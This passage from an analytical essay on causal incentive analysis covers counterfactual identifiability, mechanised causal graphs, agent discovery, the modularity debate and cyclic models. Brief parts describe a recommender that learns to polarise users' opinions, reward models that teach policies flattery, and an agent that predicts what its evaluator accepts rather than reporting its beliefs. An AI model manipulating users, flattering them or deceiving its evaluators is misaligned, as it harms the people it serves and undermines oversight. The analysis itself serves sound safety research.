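| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, Z is 1 with probability 1/2 whether X is 0 or 1, and this remains true if an experimenter sets X. Setting Z or D also gives the same results in both models, because X does not depend on them and the payoff depends on them in the same way. No experiment on these variables, alone or in combination, can therefore distinguish the models.

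In both models, the only optimal policy is to copy Z. In model A, the decision then equals E, so changing X never changes the decision. In model B, changing X always changes the decision. X therefore has a response incentive only in model B.

The difference can matter to the people involved. Suppose two colleges admit applicants who pass a test, and each hands out two versions at random without recording who got which. In the first college, men and women pass each version equally often. In the second, only men pass one version and only women pass the other. Both colleges admit half the men and half the women. But every applicant to the second college would have received the opposite decision had their gender been different, so its admissions are counterfactually unfair.

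These examples work only if the coin is exactly fair. If E landed 1 40% of the time, setting X to 1 instead of 0 in model B would raise the probability that Z is 1 from 0.4 to 0.6. An experimenter could detect that effect. Experiments can therefore establish a response incentive, but they cannot rule one out where chance affects the outcome.

Experiments also leave open how many cases a change affects. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, construct two models in which changing one variable lowers the probability of an outcome from two thirds to one third. The change reverses the outcome in every case in one model, but in only a third of cases in the other.

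### Control without any effect on the averages

A similar pair of models shows the problem for instrumental control incentives. The agent observes nothing and chooses D, which is 0 or 1. X copies W, and the payoff is 1 if X equals W. In one model W equals E, and in the other W equals D xor E.

In both models, W equals 1 with probability 1/2, X equals W, and the payoff is 1, whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore optimal. Experiments that set W or X also give the same results in both models.

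The test for an instrumental control incentive replaces X with the value it would have had under another choice, while W keeps its actual value. If W equals E, the agent's choice makes no difference to X, so the payoff stays at 1. If W equals D xor E, the other choice would have reversed W and therefore X. The new value of X then doesn't match the actual value of W, so the payoff falls to 0. Only the second model has an instrumental control incentive on X.

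This result holds only if the definition lets the alternative choice vary with the policy, because an agent that always chooses 0 has to be compared with one that chooses 1, and vice versa. Carey and colleagues explicitly allow this, but *Agent Incentives* does not specify whether it is allowed.

### When experiments are enough

*Agent Incentives* notes that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to what Pearl (2001) called a natural indirect effect, the effect one variable has on another through a chosen intermediate variable. Avin and colleagues showed that, if the exogenous terms are independent, experiments determine such an effect along any chosen set of paths unless the graph contains a recanting witness.

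A recanting witness is an intermediate variable that influences the outcome along both a path in the chosen set and a path outside it. To calculate the effect, we need the variable to take the value it would have under one choice by the agent on the first path, and the value it would have under a different choice on the second, much as a witness might change their story.

In the example above, W is a recanting witness because it influences the payoff both directly and through X. The calculation requires the joint probability of W's value under one choice and its value under the other. Experiments can measure how often W takes each value under each choice, but not how often a given pair of values would occur in the same case.

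The recommender example has no recanting witness. Posts influence clicks directly and through opinions, so only the posts have to take two values at once, and an experimenter can set the posts. The calculation of 0.35 could therefore combine the results of two separate experiments, one measuring how many users are polarised by apolitical posts and the other measuring how often users with each opinion click on political posts.

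Now suppose the diagram also shows opinions influencing which accounts a user follows, and that opinions and followed accounts both influence clicks. An analyst can still calculate the effect through opinions, but not the effect through followed accounts. Opinions are a recanting witness for that second effect, because they also influence clicks in ways that don't involve those accounts.

Avin and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through antibiotics, so experiments cannot isolate the part of AZT's effect that goes through antibiotics. Experiments can isolate the part that goes through painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkiller use.

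Later work has widened the range of data that analysts can use, but the obstacle remains. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) gives an algorithm that determines whether a given mixture of observations and experiments is enough to calculate a nested counterfactual. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms that calculating effects that involve a recanting witness still generally requires stronger assumptions. One such assumption, which Avin and colleagues mention as an exception to their result, is that all the relationships are linear.

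### What the independence assumption contributes

Even without a recanting witness, the calculation assumes that the exogenous terms are independent, which experimenters can check only in part. They can test whether users whom political posts polarise are unusually likely to click on political posts, but they cannot test this for users who saw political posts but would have been polarised by apolitical ones, because they cannot identify those users. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) therefore lists independence across counterfactual worlds as a separate assumption.

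In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) object that this assumption lets analysts calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could measure. They prefer models in which each assumption concerns a single set of interventions.

We can calculate how much the assumption matters for the recommender. If all users were moderate, 30% would click on a political post, and if all were polarised, 80% would. Apolitical posts would polarise a tenth of users. At one extreme, all of these users would click if moderate and none if polarised, which lowers the click probability from 30% to 20%. At the other extreme, all of them would click if polarised and none if moderate, which raises it to 40%.

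Without the independence assumption, the experiments therefore show only that the figure lies between 0.20 and 0.40. The recommender obtains 0.60, which is above this whole range, so it has an instrumental control incentive on opinions whether or not the assumption holds. The assumption affects only how much of the recommender's success we attribute to changing opinions.

### Dawid's objection

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid argued that researchers should avoid counterfactuals when predicting the effects of an action. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so conclusions drawn from counterfactuals may depend on assumptions that nobody can check. He recommended Bayesian decision analysis, which needs only the probabilities of outcomes under each available action. Dawid (2014) continued to defend an approach without potential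 responses or deterministic functions.

Dawid also endorsed a principle he called Jeffreys's Law, which holds that models that no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. Both pairs of models above violate it. The objection is awkward for incentive analysts because *Agent Incentives* credits Dawid with first proposing, in 2002, the kind of model it uses.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals about single cases amount to predictions. When someone asks whether aspirin cured their headache, Pearl interprets them as asking whether aspirin will help them next time. Researchers can test this by following people through repeated headaches, provided each person's relevant characteristics stay the same.

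Repeating the experiment can distinguish models A and B if E keeps its value between trials, because changing X would then leave Z alone in model A and reverse it in model B. If each trial brings a new coin toss, repetition can't distinguish them. Recommender users fall somewhere in between. Many of their traits last from month to month, but a month of political posts may change a user before researchers can test them again.

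Pearl also argued that Dawid's warning defeats itself. If a conclusion has no practical consequences, a mistaken assumption behind it does no harm, and if it has consequences, they can be used to test the assumption. In our example, the consequences depend on who can learn E. Model B is a simple cipher with E as its key, so someone who knows E can work out X from the agent's decision, which they could not do in model A. Anyone who knows E can also test which model is correct, so Pearl's argument holds here, but an auditor who does not know E cannot run that test.

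### Running a program again

A program's random choices usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed produces the same sequence. An engineer can therefore rerun a single case with the same random numbers, change X, and see whether the decision changes.

Avin and colleagues explain that their two models remain indistinguishable because, by assumption, nobody can hold the exogenous terms fixed. An engineer can hold them fixed in a program by setting its random seed. Dawid himself allowed that we can reach clear conclusions about the causes of observed effects when we have an essentially deterministic theory, and a program with a fixed seed provides one.

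The same method works for instrumental control incentives. The engineer runs the program with the alternative choice and records X. The engineer then runs it with the original choice and the same seed, overwrites X with the recorded value, and reads the payoff. This works even when W is a recanting witness, because the engineer obtains both of W's values for the same case.

If changing X makes the program draw an extra random number, every later draw shifts, and that alone may change the decision. Giving each function its own random number generator prevents this and matches the structural model, in which each variable has its own exogenous term. Programs that run on several processors at once can also vary between runs, even with a fixed seed.

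A rerun may also settle a question that hardly matters. A programmer can simulate a coin toss by returning 1 either when a random number is below one half or when it is above. If the program uses the first rule for men and the second for women, every applicant would have received the opposite result had their gender been different. But if nobody can predict or choose the random numbers, it is hard to see what complaint an applicant would have. The college with two versions of its test is different because the hidden variable reflects something about the test that the college ought to correct.

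People cannot be restarted from a saved state. Engineers could rerun a simulation of the users, but they would learn only how the simulated users would have responded. They still could not determine the counterfactuals that worry designers most, which concern how a recommender affected somebody's opinions.

### How the three accounts treat the difference

Process theorists have an advantage when nobody can rerun the case. Model B requires something to carry the value of X to whatever computes Z, while model A does not. If an auditor establishes that no signal from X can reach Z or the agent, directly or indirectly, X has no response incentive. The auditor can therefore use physical isolation to rule out an influence that experiments would miss. But nobody can trace a post's effect through a user's brain in this much detail.

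Lewis's account gives the single-case claims a meaning even if no one can test them. If the coin landed before X took its value, the closest world in which X is different has the same coin result, so Z would have been different in model B but not in model A. The answer is less clear if the coin lands afterwards and its result is pure chance. Lewis gives little or no weight to approximate similarity after the change, so he need not say that the coin would have landed the same way. A structural model holds E fixed regardless of when the coin lands.

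For interventionists, whether X influences Z in model B depends on what E represents. If E is a definite fact, such as a stored seed or the version of a test, we can treat E = 0 as one of the background circumstances that Woodward's definition allows, and an intervention on X then changes Z. If E only stands for chance, the intervention leaves the probabilities unchanged, and interventionists have no reason to say that X influences Z. This seems right, but it means an analyst has to say what the exogenous terms represent before claiming a response incentive.

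### Doing without counterfactuals

Analysts could avoid the problem by defining both incentives in terms of interventions alone. X would have a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X changed the probabilities of the agent's decisions. For instrumental control, we would hold the agent's actual choice fixed and compare two expected payoffs, one with X drawn at random from the values it takes under that choice and one with X drawn from the values it takes under an alternative.

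For the recommender, this comparison gives 0.60 and 0.35, and experiments can measure both figures without the independence assumption. The new definition also keeps the main advantage of the old one. A chess program still has no instrumental control incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation if no move could make that more likely. Neither of the two models with W has the incentive, because the two draws of X have the same distribution.

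The restricted definitions keep everything we need to predict which policy an agent will choose. An agent that maximises expected utility compares policies by their average payoffs, and models that give the same predictions for every experiment also give the same average payoffs. Under the counterfactual definition, one model in the pair with W has an incentive even though the agent earns 1 whatever it does.

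*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows how much analysts can do at this level. It defines a causal influence diagram by a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes, without structural functions, so it does not distinguish model A from model B. Its main theorem concerns a different gap in the evidence. An agent that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts what its evaluator will accept can behave identically throughout training. They would behave differently where the evaluator makes mistakes, so an experiment outside the training conditions could in principle distinguish them. The theorem therefore does not support the counterfactual definitions, and Dawid's objection does not apply to it.

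Some nested counterfactuals can also be turned into experiments. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) proposes dividing a treatment into parts that act through different paths, which researchers could assign separately in a future trial. A recommender could show users apolitical posts for a month and then test them with political ones. If the earlier posts affect clicks on the test day only through opinions, and the test posts do not have time to change opinions, the click rate directly measures the quantity that lay between 0.20 and 0.40. The approach agrees with the counterfactual one except where there is a recanting witness. No division of the posts could make a user's opinions take one value for choosing accounts to follow and another for clicking.

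The restricted definitions can miss differences that matter when designers care about what happens to particular people. An analyst who used the restricted definition of a response incentive would find no difference between the two colleges, because gender does not change anyone's average chance of admission. Yet in the second college, gender decides the result for every applicant once they have received a version of the test. The analyst would notice this only if the college recorded who received which version.

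## Mechanisms that adapt to one another

An experimenter who changes one part of a system usually assumes that the other parts will keep working as before. This is often reasonable for physical processes. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in much the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Decision rules are less stable. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will charge a different price, so a change in how sales depend on price also changes how the firm sets its price.

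The firm's behaviour violates modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change without changing the others. Incentive analyses rely on this assumption, but the agents they study can violate it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by treating mechanisms as variables, so that a graph can show which mechanisms adapt to which others.

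### Mechanisms as variables

A mechanised causal graph contains a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, with an arrow from the mechanism variable to the ordinary one. The value of a mechanism variable is the rule for how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. For a decision, this is the agent's decision rule. An arrow between two mechanism variables means that one rule adapts to the other.

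In the mouse example from *Discovering Agents*, the mouse's choice influences its position, which influences whether it gets the cheese. Going right succeeds with probability 0.70, but the mouse learns to go left if experimenters usually put the cheese there instead. It also learns to go left if more ice makes it slip the wrong way three times out of four. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, even though the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.9. The graph therefore has arrows to the mouse's decision rule from the mechanism for its position and the mechanism for whether it gets the cheese.

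Kenton and colleagues adapt a test from Koller and Milch for working out from the ordinary diagram which mechanisms matter to a decision rule. To test a variable V, analysts imagine a new variable that influences only V. They draw an arrow from V's mechanism to the decision rule if, given the decision and the agent's observations, the new variable is d-connected to a utility that the decision can influence. For instance, a recommender that observes whether each user is impressionable does not need to know how common impressionable users are, because the observation blocks the path from the new variable to clicks.

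This test relies on an assumption about how agents choose, which Hammond and colleagues make explicit by specifying which decision rules an agent would be willing to adopt given the other mechanisms. The agent may accept only the best available rule or any rule that is good enough. The ordinary variables still form a graph without cycles, but the mechanisms can adapt to one another in a cycle, so there may be several stable outcomes or none.

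### Interventions before and after the agent chooses a policy

Suppose the mouse has learned to go right, and for a single trial experimenters put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. The mouse still goes right and finds the cheese with probability 0.30. If they do the same for many trials, the mouse learns to go left and finds it with probability 0.70. Hammond and colleagues call the first change a post-policy intervention, which acts on an ordinary variable and leaves every mechanism variable unchanged. They call the second a pre-policy intervention, which acts on a mechanism variable, so its effects can spread to the decision rule.

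The effect of a change depends on whether the agent knows about it when it adopts its policy. In the main example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes only the worker's education. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. In one stable outcome, nobody goes to university and the hiring system would reject anyone who did. If someone then forces the worker to attend university and the firm doesn't know, the system still rejects the worker, whose average payoff is −1.5.

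If the firm instead knows in advance that a lottery will decide who goes to university, a degree is no evidence of temperament. The firm then gains 0.5 on average by hiring and loses 0.5 by rejecting, so it hires everyone. A worker whom the lottery sends to university now gets 3.5 on average. The worker does the same thing in both cases, but the hiring system adapts only in this one.

Hammond and colleagues assumed that either every agent learns of an intervention in time to adapt to it or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) also covers cases where only some agents do. For example, a platform might retrain its recommender to account for a new rule that its users never hear about.

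The incentive concepts already involve both kinds of change. To calculate value of control, we let the agent choose its policy together with a new function for X, so the policy can adapt. To test for a response incentive, we fix the policy first and then intervene on X. The diagrams in *Agent Incentives* do not show this difference, because they have no variables for mechanisms.

### A causal definition of an agent

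Kenton and colleagues define agents by their capacity to adapt, which excludes things that are useful only by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be the best possible object for blocking it, but the rock is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

To find out what an agent wants, we also have to separate what it values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice and to changes in the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two with what they call terminal edges. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if it passes two tests:

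- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after experimenters stop W from affecting anything else.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism after experimenters stop V from affecting anything else.

Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the edge from the position's mechanism fails the first test. The edge from the cheese's mechanism passes it, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. It also passes the second test, because if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is its utility and its position is neither.

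Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, in which decisions influence utilities, and separate agents do not share a utility.
2. Agents choose optimally after any change to the mechanisms, in every situation they might face.
3. An agent with several equally good decision rules breaks the tie in a fixed order.
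4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption excludes some systems that safety researchers care about. If a robot and a human share the same utility, as in a well-known proposal for robots that learn what people want, the procedure treats them as a single agent. The second assumption is also demanding. A slow learner may ignore a change that an optimal agent would respond to, and experimenters would then miss an arrow. The fourth assumption limits what the theorem establishes about agency. The theorem shows that if only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, experimenters can find the decisions by looking for this adaptation. It does not show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent.

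Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history we include. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a recommender with a fixed policy is not an agent by this definition, but the training process that produced the policy is. A language model that changes its plan when someone describes a change in its surroundings may be an agent without further training.

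### Two diagrams that missed an influence

The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which earns utility from predicted clicks, has no instrumental control incentive on opinions according to the graphical test. Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the click model comes from. Developers commonly train such models on past users' clicks, which reflect how earlier posts affected those users' opinions.

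In the recommender example, a model trained on past users' clicks predicts a click probability of 0.60 for political posts and 0.49 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows political posts. If political posts polarised only 10% of users instead of 60%, their click probability would fall to 0.35, and the recommender would switch to apolitical posts after its developers retrained the click model on the new data. The two click probabilities are equal when political posts polarise 38% of users, so the recommender shows political posts only if they polarise more than that.

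The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for opinions to the click model, which is the mechanism for utility, and another from the click model to the decision rule. The recommender adapts to how posts change opinions, and Kenton and colleagues take this as evidence that it influences opinions in a goal-directed way. They suspect that *Agent Incentives* assumes a different kind of click model, one that actually predicts what users would click if they still had their original opinions. The ordinary diagram is the same for both click models.

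The theorem in *Agent Incentives* remains true. With the click model fixed, changing one user's opinion does not change the predicted clicks that the recommender earns from that user. But opinions may still have shaped the policy. A similar problem is likely to arise when developers train a reward model on people's ratings. If raters respond well to flattery, the reward model will give flattery high scores, and the policy trained on it will learn to produce flattery.

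The other correction concerns actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates the reward that each available action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose one action leads to a state with a reward of 5 and another to a state with a reward of 2. A well-trained critic estimates these rewards correctly, and the actor takes the first action. If the rewards were swapped, the critic would learn the new values and the actor would switch actions, so together they steer towards whichever state has the higher reward.

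An analyst might draw this system with the critic as its only agent and accurate estimates as the critic's goal. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility, so by the graphical test the critic has no instrumental control incentive on either. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with raising this case as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

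Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, a critic and an actor. The critic adapts to how actions lead to states. The actor adapts to the critic's estimates, so it responds to the states only indirectly. The single-agent test does not apply to this diagram, and Kenton and colleagues leave a test for the agents' joint influence to later work. But analysts can merge the actor and critic into one agent that chooses actions to obtain reward. The single-agent test then finds an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

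Both errors involve a variable whose mechanism adapts but which the analyst did not treat as a decision. This variable is the predicted clicks in the recommender and the actor's choice in the actor-critic system. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust graphical incentive analysis only when the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming arrows. From an ordinary diagram, we can work out the arrows into decision rules but not those into other mechanisms.

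The condition is probably stricter than necessary. For example, if a newspaper changes its delivery schedule as the climate changes, the mechanism for delivery adapts to the mechanism for weather, but Mr Jones can still safely ignore his newspaper when he decides whether to water the lawn. The dangerous arrows are those that connect what an agent influences to what it is trained to pursue. Until someone proves a more exact condition, analysts have to look for these arrows case by case.

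### Whether causation requires modularity

Philosophers disagreed about modularity before anyone applied it to AI systems. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) defended the principle, used throughout causal modelling, that once we know a variable's direct causes, anything the variable does not influence gives no further information about it. They relied on modularity to argue that giving up this principle means also giving up the view that causes are means of manipulating their effects. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), Woodward also built modularity into his account of mechanisms, requiring that one could in principle change how one part behaves independently of the others.

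In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) replied with the example of a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes the rack open and also breaks an electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster is intact. If each effect needed a cause of its own, the lever would not cause the rack to move, which is absurd.

Hausman argued that even effects with a common cause differ in some of the other factors that help or disturb them. Cartwright considers whether the bolt could therefore serve as the rack's own cause. She answers that the bolt is part of what makes this device a toaster of this design, and so part of the reason the causal law holds, rather than a further cause operating within the toaster. She also imagines a machine that works only in a vacuum, inside a case that nobody can open without disturbing every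 part. Someone who insists on modularity has to say either that such a machine is impossible or that its parts do not affect one another.

Woodward could reply, as he does about the moon and the tides, that interventions need not be physically possible. We can calculate what the rack would do if it came loose. But Cartwright objects that we would normally need to know how the toaster works to say what would happen, so the imagined intervention adds nothing to our knowledge of its causes.

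Cartwright also asks why anyone would believe that every causal system is modular. One explanation she proposes is wishful thinking, since causal inference would be easier if the belief were true. She credits the philosopher Arthur Fine with another, that her opponents confuse the conditions that make causation easy to test with the conditions for causation itself. But even testing does not always require modularity. Doctors usually cannot give patients a drug without also giving them the experience of being treated, which may itself help. They can test the drug without separating the two by giving the control group a dummy treatment and comparing the results. The comparison accounts for the effect of being treated, even if that effect is not zero.

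The exchange narrowed the disagreement without ending it. In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2007), Cartwright accepts that a relationship is causal if it stays the same under suitable interventions, and considers this important for testing causal claims. She rejects the further claim that every effect must be separately manipulable. *From metaphysics to method* (2007) adds that Hausman and Woodward's premise concerns which relationships pass a certain test, not whether we can use causes to manipulate effects. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward concede that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument, and they reconstruct the argument. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argue that violations of the principle would conflict with our expectation that correlations do not arise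 spontaneously.

Cartwright seems right that a cause can have an effect that cannot be changed separately, as when the lever moves the rack. Incentive analysts can accept this, but they need modularity at particular points, because they replace a user's opinion and assume that clicks still depend on posts and opinions as before. For each diagram, they can ask whether the replacement would leave the other mechanisms unchanged.

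### Whether mechanism variables save the interventionist account

Interventionists can handle adaptive agents more easily than the toaster. The mouse's decision rule responds to the ice, but experimenters can still change the ice without changing the rule, either by limiting the change to a single trial or by preventing the mouse from learning. If we treat mechanisms as variables, adaptation is another causal influence that we can define by interventions. The arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the decision rule means that the rule would change if experimenters moved the cheese in a way the mouse could learn about.

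This also moves the assumption of modularity to the mechanism variables. Each of these has its own function, such as the learning process that turns experience of the ice into a decision rule, and we have to assume that this learning process stays the same when the ice changes. That is plausible for a mouse over a few weeks, but it may not be for a recommender. If clicks fall because users have become harder to polarise, the company may replace the learning algorithm or the reward. We could add a variable for the company's choices, but the rule behind those choices might adapt as well.

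The regress stops when the analyst reaches something that does not adapt over the period of interest. The source code of a learning algorithm often stays fixed, and an engineer can check whether anyone has changed it. Moving the assumption of fixedness to the source code is therefore an improvement, because the assumption is more likely to be true there and easier to check.

It can still fail there because the fifth assumption in the correctness theorem requires experimenters to be able to install any deterministic function for each variable. No experimenter can arbitrarily choose how people's opinions depend on posts. Inside a program, a single neural network may both predict users' reactions and choose posts, so retraining it to predict differently may also change what it chooses. This resembles the toaster, with shared weights in place of the bolt. An analyst can merge prediction and choice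 into one variable, as with the actor and critic, but then learns nothing about how they affect each other.

The counterfactual account also faces these difficulties. If we suppose that the cheese had been on the left today, Lewis's account keeps history the same until shortly beforehand, so the mouse has learned nothing new and still goes right. To ask how an informed mouse would behave, we have to suppose that the cheese had been on the left long enough for the mouse to learn this. Lewis's account can handle either supposition, but the analyst has to distinguish them. Gallow's objection that counterfactuals do not guarantee modularity also applies to claims about how mechanisms depend on one another.

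Physical connections are useful evidence here. A click model can adapt to how posts change opinions only if records of users' behaviour reach its training data. An engineer can therefore discover the arrow missing from the redesigned recommender's diagram by tracing where the training data comes from, without running an experiment. However, the process account does not explain what the arrow means, because the probability that a post polarises someone is not an object that carries energy or momentum to the click model.

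### How the choice of variables affects the answer

Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. If the analyst leaves out a utility, the procedure labels its direct causes as utilities. If the analyst leaves out a decision, the procedure labels its direct effects as decisions. Their example involves a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

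| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each answer is reasonable, because someone designed the blueprint both to get correct readings and to get a certain kind of thermometer. But the answers can mislead an analyst who forgets what the model omits. If the model omits the cheese, for example, the mouse appears to value being on the right for its own sake.

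The choice of variables can also hide an agent altogether. The recommender example shows that including one variable on the path from a decision to its utility, which Kenton and colleagues suggest is sufficient, does not always prevent this. Suppose the model contains posts and opinions but not clicks. Even if posts could not change opinions, the recommender would show apolitical posts to a population where a tenth of users are polarised and political posts to one where six tenths are. Its decision rule therefore still responds to the mechanism for opinions after experimenters cut the link from posts to opinions. The arrow fails the second test for a terminal edge, so the procedure finds no decision. Adding clicks to the model solves the problem.

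### Whether goal-directedness is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. Their main target is a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises a given utility function.

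Some of their examples concern agents that cannot affect the outcome. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. A stone cannot move, so its behaviour is trivially optimal. If a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it wants to be there.

These cases are easier to judge by changing the environment, as the definition in *Discovering Agents* requires, than by watching a system in a single environment. If experimenters put cheese in the maze and keep moving it, the mouse that wants cheese will adapt, the wanderer will not, and the stone will stay where it is. If one route led away from the black hole, the mouse's choice of route would be evidence of what it wanted.

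A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, either now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. Experimenters can distinguish some of these goals by swapping the cheese for bread or delaying the meal. But they can always think of another condition, and some pairs of goals will lead to the same behaviour in every test they can run.

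This shows that the evidence never singles out one exact description of a goal, but it does not mean that the evidence reflects only the observer's choice of model. Once researchers have specified the variables and interventions, whether the mouse's decision rule changes is a fact about the mouse. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference but is a matter of fact once we have chosen one. Choosing the variables does require judgement, and a designer who asks whether a recommender "wants" to polarise people has to say which alternatives the answer should exclude.

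Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment shows only that these classifiers could not identify the task from the raw weights. A researcher could probably identify it by checking which task's examples each network classified correctly.

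Finally, they argue that the calculations become intractable when agents respond to one another, as when two mice compete for the same cheese. This is a serious practical limit, but they note that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They propose simulating agents in realistic environments and observing how the agents' behaviour changes under different constraints. This will involve changing mechanisms and looking for adaptation, much as Kenton and colleagues recommend.

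## Cycles and mutual dependence

In a causal influence diagram, mechanisms can adapt to one another in a cycle, but ordinary variables cannot form a cycle. An analyst who knows the policy and the exogenous terms can therefore compute each variable from its direct causes, starting with variables that have none. Every policy then has exactly one expected utility, and X(d), the value X would take if the agent chose d, is unique, as all four incentive concepts require.

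Many systems that analysts want to study contain feedback. For example, political posts polarise a user, who then clicks on more political posts, so the recommender shows more of them. Agents can also depend on one another strategically, when each chooses the decision rule that is best given the others' rules.

### Two variables that influence each other

Let X be the share of political posts a user sees and Y the user's polarisation, both measured as departures from their usual levels. Suppose that

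X = aY + E₁ and Y = bX + E₂.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − ab)X = E₁ + aE₂. If ab is not 1, there is exactly one solution:

X = (E₁ + aE₂) / (1 − ab) and Y = (bE₁ + E₂) / (1 − ab).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, adding 1 to E₁ raises X by 1.67, because the extra posts increase polarisation, which leads to still more posts.

Setting X to x replaces the first equation and leaves Y = bx + E₂. Each unit of X then adds 0.8 to Y. If E₁ and E₂ were independent and had equal variance, a researcher who only observed users would find a steeper slope of 1.04, because polarisation also influences posts.

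If ab = 1, the equations have infinitely many solutions when E₁ + aE₂ = 0 and none otherwise. Setting X still gives a unique solution, because the intervention breaks the loop. A model can therefore have no solution without an intervention but a unique one under some interventions.

An intervention can also destroy a solution, as Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, show with an example that we can adapt to the recommender. Let S be the share of political posts, P the user's polarisation and M the effect of a moderation team that counteracts the posts:

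S = P + E₁, P = S + M + E₂, M = −S + E₃.

The moderators exactly offset the posts, so P = E₂ + E₃. If M is fixed at some value m, posts and polarisation reinforce each other with nothing to offset them, and the equations have no solution unless E₁ + E₂ + m = 0. Fixing S as well restores a unique solution. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) points out that an intervention on such a model is still well defined as a change to its equations. But when only M is fixed, a designer can't use those equations to work out how polarised users would become.

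### Games with no answer or several

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player's best reply is to copy the second, and the second player's best reply is to do the opposite of the first. If X is the first player's choice and Y is the second's, with heads as 1 and tails as −1, the best replies are X = Y and Y = −X, and no combination of heads and tails satisfies both.

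The game has an equilibrium, a state in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, only if the players may randomise. In equilibrium, each shows heads with probability one half. But every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays this way, so playing the same way is one of many best replies. A function that returned a single best reply to each of the opponent's strategies could return this one only by an arbitrary choice.

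A coordination game has the opposite problem, in that it can have several equilibria. Suppose two AI assistants exchange files, and each earns 1 if they choose the same format, A or B, and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium both choose A, and in another both choose B. In a third, each chooses at random with equal probability and earns 0.5 on average.

Suppose a designer doubles the reward for matching on A. Both using A and both using B are still equilibria, with payoffs of 2 and 1. In the random equilibrium, each assistant now chooses A only a third of the time, because this makes the two formats equally rewarding for the other (2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3), and the average payoff is 2/3. The model therefore does not determine whether the higher reward would make format A more common.

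### Reasoning without a unique solution

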